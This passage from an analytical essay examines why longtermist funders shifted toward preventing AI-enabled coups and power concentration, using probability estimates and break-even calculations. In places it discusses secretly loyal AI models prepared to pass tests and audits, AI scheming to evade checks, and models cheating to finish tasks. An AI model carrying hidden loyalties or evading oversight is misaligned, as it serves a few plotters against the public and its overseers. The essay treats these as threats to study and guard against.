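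| Mid-2026 | Longview invites proposals | Plausible within five years, hard to reverse, neglected | None | Recommends Forethought to donors |

The Future of Life Institute's programme began before Forethought's report existed. The other four cases all involve Forethought or people close to it, so any agreement among them would be weaker evidence than agreement among four independent groups.

### Timing and citations

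Davidson's 10% and the AI Futures Project's 2–20% can't have caused the Future of Life Institute's programme, Forethought's report or the June 2025 ranking, because all three came before both estimates. The estimates could have contributed to 80,000 Hours' December 2025 update of its April profile, when both were public, and to the surveys and Longview's call, which came later.

The December profile is the most informative case, because Hadshar was willing to quote forecasts. She used a Metaculus figure for autonomous weapons and a survey of AI researchers, but left out both Davidson's 10% and the 2–20% guesses that open Kastner's story. The reading list at the end of the 80,000 Hours article includes Kastner's story, and she probably knew Davidson's figure because she had written the coups report with him. Perhaps she agreed with Davidson that his number was made up. Still, it would be odd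 to omit the only directly relevant probabilities if they had done much to persuade her.

Citations can understate the estimates' influence, since people often leave out what their colleagues already know. A grantmaker at Longview Philanthropy could have had an estimate in mind and seen no reason to publish it. But Longview didn't require one from applicants either. It asked for a 300-word project proposal, a budget, résumés and some basic details.

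There is one good example of a low estimate affecting these decisions. In 2024, 80,000 Hours kept stable totalitarianism out of its top tier because it thought the risk was low, at about 0.3% in a century. A rough calculation helps show whether the difference between a 5% and a 10% risk would also matter.

### How far the probability could fall

The calculation depends on how much more effort goes into AI safety than into preventing power grabs. In a May 2026 comment on Hutchinson's post, MacAskill guessed that the effective altruism and AI safety communities put 10 to 100 times as much money and labour into AI safety as into extreme human power concentration, after adjusting for quality. He put a question mark after the guess, and he thought people were shifting their priorities partly to correct this imbalance. The headcounts from 80,000 Hours give a ratio of around 25.

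What follows is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose AI takeover and a human power grab each have a probability of 10%, as Davidson roughly thought. Suppose also that they are equally bad and equally tractable, and that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the money already there. The two problems tie at the margin when

p(power grab) = p(AI takeover) × R(power grabs) / R(AI takeover)

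With a tenfold gap in resources, that is 10% × 1/10 = 1%. With a hundredfold gap, it is 10% × 1/100 = 0.1%.

Someone could lower their estimate from 10% to 1%, and the next dollar spent on preventing power grabs would still do at least as much good. Every estimate in the AI Futures Project's range is above both thresholds.

It would take a lot to push the estimate below 1%. Davidson described an obstacle to company coups that might lower it part of the way. He told AXRP that a secretly loyal chatbot would have to help design hundreds of specialised military systems, because it wouldn't control drones directly. It would have to ensure that the same few people ultimately controlled all of these systems, even though contractors and military security staff would be checking the designs. He thought this might prove impossible. But a president could demand loyal systems openly, so a sceptic would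 need a separate reason to dismiss the risk of a coup by a president.

The comparison changes when the two problems differ in other ways. The table shows how likely power grabs must be to tie with AI takeover, with the probability of AI takeover held at 10%.

| Power grabs compared with AI takeover | Tenfold resource gap | Hundredfold resource gap |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as bad | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| Equally bad and tractable | 1% | 0.1% |
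| Half as tractable | 2% | 0.2% |
| A fifth as tractable | 5% | 0.5% |
| A tenth as bad | 10% | 1% |
| A tenth as bad and a fifth as tractable | 50% | 5% |

The estimates start to matter in the last three rows. If power grabs are a fifth as tractable and the resource gap is tenfold, the break-even point is 5%, so a funder who put the risk at 20% should favour work on power grabs and one who put it at 2% should favour work on AI takeover. If a human dictator would instead be a tenth as bad as misaligned AI, the break-even point is exactly Davidson's 10%. Davidson leans towards thinking human takeover is worse, so the exact figure should matter little to him unless power grabs are much harder to prevent, but it should matter to someone who thinks misaligned AI would be much worse.

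Tractability, *T*, could be high or even negative. Davidson thought the United States had so few checks on AI companies or on the president's use of AI that even a single national project might lower the risk of a coup, if its designers took that risk seriously. He also suggested fairly simple safeguards, such as having two companies audit each other's models for secret loyalties, or having one company's system run a military robot while the other's could shut it down. If measures like these work, early grants could achieve a lot. But 80,000 Hours warns that some measures could make a power grab more likely. In that case *T* is negative, and a higher probability makes the grant worse.

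The resource gap is also less certain than it looks, because some of the same work counts for both problems. Suppose AI safety gets $100 million, work on power grabs gets $1–10 million, and a fifth of the AI safety money goes to audits and security that would also stop a human plotter. The total effort against power grabs is then $21–30 million, the gap shrinks to a factor of three to five, and the break-even probability rises to 2–3%. That is still well below 10%, but the estimate from the most sceptical member of the AI Futures Project would now be at or just below break-even.

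### A coup in one country

All of this treats Davidson's 10% estimate for a coup in the United States as if it were the probability of the wider concentration of power that 80,000 Hours ranks and Longview wants to prevent.

To get from one to the other, a coup has to spread:

P(extreme concentration) = P(US coup) × P(it leads to control of the world) + P(other routes)

If a third of American coups led to control of the world, the first term would be about 3%. If only one in twenty did, it would be 0.5%, which is below the break-even point for a tenfold gap. Nobody has published a figure for the other routes, which include economic ones and coups in other countries.

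Davidson gave AXRP some reasons to expect a coup in the United States to spread to the rest of the world. He thinks the country probably wouldn't dominate others if power inside it stayed distributed. Many powerful Americans believe in democracy and trade, and American companies would compete to sell AI abroad, which would keep prices down. A dictator could order those companies to charge as much as foreign buyers would pay, and could ignore foreigners' interests. 80,000 Hours agrees that someone who took over the United States or China might be able to go on to dominate the world if the country also led in AI, but thinks there might be a long path from seizing one institution to running everything.

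People can also disagree about how much a coup matters if it doesn't spread. Davidson described a hard-nosed view on which a new dictator in a weak country hardly counts, because the country would never control much of the long-term future. On a humanitarian view, the dictatorship would be awful for the people living there, whatever its effect on the long-term future. A longtermist funder and a human rights group could accept the same 10% estimate and get very different results from the formula.

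### Neglectedness and new money

Neglectedness is the reason people give most often. Davidson used it in April 2025, when he announced the coups report, and again that August. 80,000 Hours used it in June and December, and MacAskill in May 2026. In *New RFP on extreme power concentration*, the Longview programme officer who announced the call wrote that this "may be one of the most important and neglected problems".

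Neglectedness has a weakness as an explanation for the change since 2023, because the problem was just as neglected before. AI safety did grow, so the gap between it and work on power grabs probably widened. But many dangers are neglected, most of them because they are very unlikely. A funder has to think a risk is fairly likely, or at least very bad, before the small number of people working on it is a reason to spend money.

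New money may explain part of the timing. Longview directed more than $50 million in 2025, across all its causes, and expected to grow in 2026. When a funder's budget grows quickly, its best-known grantees can't absorb all the money, so it looks for new fields to fund. Longview told applicants to its 2026 call that it had the resources for ambitious work and encouraged them to aim high. In 2025 it had also helped start other fields, such as digital sentience, the study of whether AI systems can have feelings. We would expect this if funders were moving into neglected areas in general because they had more money, whatever they thought about coups.

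New money doesn't explain the Future of Life Institute's programme, which began three years after the 2021 gift that funded it. It doesn't explain the surveys very well either, since the summit's attendees thought AI safety was short of people rather than funds. It probably helps explain how large Longview's call could be, and it may explain why there was a call in 2026, but it doesn't explain much about why the subject was power.

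### Politics

Politics was a factor from the start. In July 2024, Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute objected to a handful of billionaires gaining more power. A year later, Davidson cited America's difficulty in constraining its president as one reason for his 10% estimate of power grab risk.

By May 2026, Hutchinson was listing the state of American government among the possible causes of longtermists' changed priorities. She thought the federal government was unusually opposed to safety-focused AI laws and less respectful of the separation of powers than people might have expected it to be when very powerful AI arrived. Chief executives of AI companies face fewer limits if Congress won't regulate those companies, as does a president who ignores the other branches.

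Hutchinson also mentioned a less respectable way for politics to matter. OpenAI and DeepMind talked a lot about keeping the world safe when they started. In November 2023, OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove its chief executive, and most of the board was replaced. Events like this made it vivid that some of the main players wanted power. Hutchinson pointed out that a person might find this alarming even if it was no worse than they should have predicted. In that case they shouldn't change their estimate of the risk, though they will probably give the risk more attention.

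The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US government over military use of its models may have influenced Longview's call, which covers closely related subjects, though Longview doesn't mention the dispute. The choice of subjects could also have come from Forethought's report, which recommended rules for contracts between companies and governments a year earlier. The dispute came too late to have affected the 2024 grants, the report or the ranking.

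The effect of politics is hard to separate from the effect of the estimates, because bad political news is a reason to raise them. Suppose Davidson had doubled his 2% estimate for political trends alone because of news from Washington, and still thought AI made a coup five times as likely. His total would have risen from 10% to 20%. That is a large increase, but under the equal assumptions above it wouldn't have changed where the next dollar should go.

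### Timelines and confidence in alignment

If very advanced AI is coming sooner, every problem it causes becomes more urgent. 80,000 Hours decided in April 2025 to focus on the arrival of AGI, and several AI problems rose on its list. Shorter timelines explain why power concentration could overtake pandemics, but they explain less well why anyone would move effort from AI takeover to power grabs, since they make both equally more urgent. In the larger February survey, the respondents who expected AGI soonest were the ones who wanted more work on misaligned AI.

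One argument connects faster progress with power grabs in particular. Davidson expects secret loyalties to become feasible before AI systems can scheme successfully on their own, because a scheming system has to work out by itself how to pass every test and when to act, while a human plotter could have a million AI researchers prepare a model for those tests in advance.

The other argument, from Hutchinson, is about the speed of AI progress rather than its timing. If AI went from useless to superintelligent in days, nobody would have time to plan a takeover with it. If it improved over many decades, governments could adapt. At a speed in between, a few people would notice what was coming and make plans while institutions were still catching up. She thinks progress so far looks like this middle case.

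Hutchinson also thought alignment looked more promising than many longtermists had expected ten years earlier. Language models understand vague instructions, and when their aims diverge from their users', those aims are often easy to recognise, such as finishing a task even by cheating. More people also work on alignment now, so one more adds less. But attendees at the February summit disagreed in their memos about how well alignment was going, and some thought current models were already misaligned in ways that would be dangerous in more capable systems.

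Confidence in alignment affects both sides of the comparison. If a funder lowers its estimate for AI takeover from 20% to 10%, then with a tenfold gap, the break-even point for power grabs falls from 2% to 1%. This has the same effect on the next grant as doubling the estimate for power grabs, even though that estimate hasn't changed.

Plotters need to trust their AI, so growing confidence in alignment should also raise the estimate for power grabs a little. In the AXRP interview, Filan tried to reassure himself that distrust would deter them. Suppose a chief executive is 95% sure that his secretly loyal model is really loyal to him. Filan argued that a 5% chance of handing the world to a misaligned AI is a terrible bet for someone who already has a comfortable life. Davidson wasn't convinced, because companies may well release models despite a similar risk, and adding a secret loyalty might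 not increase that risk much. But he accepted that a plotter would want to spread his systems faster than he otherwise would, and that worries about misalignment would hold him back. 80,000 Hours makes the same point in its profile.

The probability of AI takeover, rather than of a power grab, may have influenced the shift. There are far more published estimates of takeover risk, and people had been arguing about them for years.

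### Something politicians can understand

Many people find a dictator with a robot army easier to take seriously than a machine with its own goals. One reader of Forethought's announcement thought power grab risk might be easy to pitch to governments. Another thought the public might grasp it more easily than misalignment, and so might be more willing to support a pause in AI development.

As AI became a mainstream subject, AI safety groups found allies who didn't care about the far future and didn't believe AI would cause extinction. They can all agree on preventing a concentration of power, which gives them a reason to talk about it more. Hutchinson suspected that this had affected people's priorities, perhaps without their realising it, since people who talk about a problem more may come to think it matters more.

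This appeal has limits. A head of state is one of the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, so asking the government for help means asking one of those people to accept limits on their own power. Longview warned applicants that their work could be politicised, and 80,000 Hours recommended less adversarial language and told most readers not to work on the problem directly. This caution suggests that neither organisation chose the subject mainly for its popularity.

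### A small network

Rose Hadshar is the clearest link between two of the cases. She co-wrote Forethought's coups report and wrote the longer 80,000 Hours profile. So 80,000 Hours, which ranks the problem, asked someone from the organisation that made the case for it to write the assessment.

It made sense to choose her because very few people knew the subject, and in *New 80k problem profile* she described the article as one of the only write-ups of the overall risk. But an outsider might have been more likely to ask whether the whole idea was a mistake. The article takes objections seriously and says that experts disagree about which mechanism matters most, but it doesn't name anyone who thinks the risk is negligible.

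There were other connections too. 80,000 Hours listed six organisations that had studied the problem or were interested in it, including Forethought and the Future of Life Institute, which had interviewed Davidson on its podcast. Even Hutchinson, who doubted whether the shift was justified, thanked Arden Koehler for improving her post. Koehler had earlier made the final decisions about 80,000 Hours's ranking.

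There is nothing sinister about these connections, which are usual in small research fields, and people who know one another can pass on good arguments as easily as bad ones. The connections also matter because colleagues who talk regularly can share their probabilities without publishing them. Davidson could have mentioned 10% to Hadshar in 2024, and she could have repeated it to 80,000 Hours before the June ranking. There is no evidence that this happened, but it is the easiest way for an estimate to have had an influence without leaving a record. The same conversations could equally have spread the argument about neglectedness, or just the impression that all sensible people were now worried about coups.

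### Funders outside AI safety

Some funders who don't use probabilities of catastrophe began supporting work on AI and power at about the same time, which suggests that a probability may not have been necessary to attract funding.

The European AI & Society Fund's *Call for proposals* offered $500,000 for fellowships on AI and market power, with money from the Open Society Foundations. It closed on 8 July 2024, more than three weeks before the Future of Life Institute announced its own programme. The fund argued that the rush to invest after ChatGPT was concentrating capital and power in a few companies, and that their head start would make them stronger still, but it gave no probability. It wanted fellows to investigate, for example, partnerships between AI developers and their infrastructure suppliers, and to find ways of challenging the companies' power. According to the European AI &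 Society Fund's *Four programmes to shape AI*, eight fellows received awards, and their topics included AI start-ups' investors and automated trading in Europe's energy market. The fund says the wider initiative is about AI that upholds "shared democratic values".

Humanity AI, the $500 million coalition of foundations that Michele Jawando co-chairs, is much bigger. *Humanity AI's $500M Coalition Just Made Its First $18M Bet* (Cummings, 2026) reports that ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, plan to spend the money over five years. They announced the first grants in May 2026. Granted AI describes purposes such as holding AI accountable for its effects on workers and government, and protecting civil rights. Cummings notes that none of nine organisations with $500,000 grants does technical AI safety research. Her account calls for a little caution because she writes for a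 company that sells help with grant applications. Another of her articles, *Humanity AI's $18M Pooled Fund Just Reshaped AI Philanthropy* (Cummings, 2026), lists twelve grantees and dates the announcement ten days later.

These funders show that people can decide to spend money on AI and power without estimating the chance of a coup. The formula suggests a reason, which is that a forecast is much less useful to a funder worried about monopolies than to one worried about permanent dictatorship. A funder worried about monopolies sees the harm as already happening, so *p* is close to 100% and *S* is moderate, whereas for permanent dictatorship *p* is low and *S* is enormous.

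Concern about markets and democracy could have produced a programme like the Future of Life Institute's 2024 grants without any help from AI safety. Those grants paid for journalism about AI companies' influence and a system to strengthen data owners' bargaining position. Humanity AI has also funded journalism, through the Pulitzer Center. The same concern would not have led to Longview's call for proposals, which excluded general technology policy and focused on secret loyalties and the command of robot armies.

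### The best case for the estimates

Explaining a call like Longview's requires some reason to take the extreme scenarios seriously, so judgements of probability still matter. In April 2025, before he gave his 10% estimate, Davidson published his view that AI-enabled coups are comparable in importance to AI takeover. 80,000 Hours put out its first profile the same month, based largely on Forethought's report, and moved the problem near the top of its list in June. Unlike the percentages, this judgement came early enough to be a possible cause of these decisions.

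The case for taking power grabs seriously doesn't need a separate probability estimate. People in AI safety already had estimates for AI takeover, often 10% or more. If AI could seize a country with everyone against it, it could presumably seize one for a person helping it from the inside. Someone who thinks AI takeover is 10% likely has to explain why an AI-assisted power grab would be only 0.1% likely. 80,000 Hours used a version of this argument in December, when it wrote that some of the same dynamics could let either misaligned AI or its human controllers take power.

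Some arguments about how likely power grabs are contain no numbers. Filan suggested to Davidson that hardly anyone would attempt one, since arms manufacturers have had plenty of fighter jets and don't stage coups at home. Davidson answered that weapons need soldiers, who are loyal to the law, and that several competing manufacturers would have to conspire. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and one AI company might end up designing most of them. Davidson also thought power grabs were more important than AI-enabled bioterrorism, though he hadn't studied the comparison in depth. He reasoned that very few people want to kill everyone, and they would have to get hold of dangerous models that everyone else wants to restrict, whereas many people want more power and some of them will control the best AI by default. 80,000 Hours also lists power concentration ahead of engineered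 pandemics.

Clare's 2024 calculation shows how much such an argument could change. The coups report is mostly about his last factor, the 5% chance that someone would get far enough ahead to succeed. If a reader found the report convincing enough to raise that to 50%, the result would be

0.25 × 0.25 × 0.5 ≈ 3%

That is ten times the old figure, and might have been enough to move the problem into the top tier. There is no sign that anyone at 80,000 Hours redid the calculation, and the problem on the list had changed by then. But an estimate could have mattered in this way without anyone publishing it.

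In May 2026, Hutchinson still wasn't sure that the risks were comparable. Her objection was more to *S* than to *p*. She questioned whether anything people do now, other than preventing extinction, can predictably affect the far future. A dictatorship might eventually collapse and leave little trace.

How much credit the estimates deserve also depends on how many more resources go to AI safety than to preventing power grabs. If AI takeover has a probability of 10% and the other terms are equal, a 0.3% estimate for power grabs is enough to favour work on preventing them when AI safety gets more than about 33 times the resources. If MacAskill's gap is close to 100, noticing how few people worked on power grabs was enough, even without becoming more worried about them. If it is close to 10, the estimate first had to rise above 0.3%. The headcounts from 80,000 Hours put the gap at about 25, where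 0.3% falls just short.
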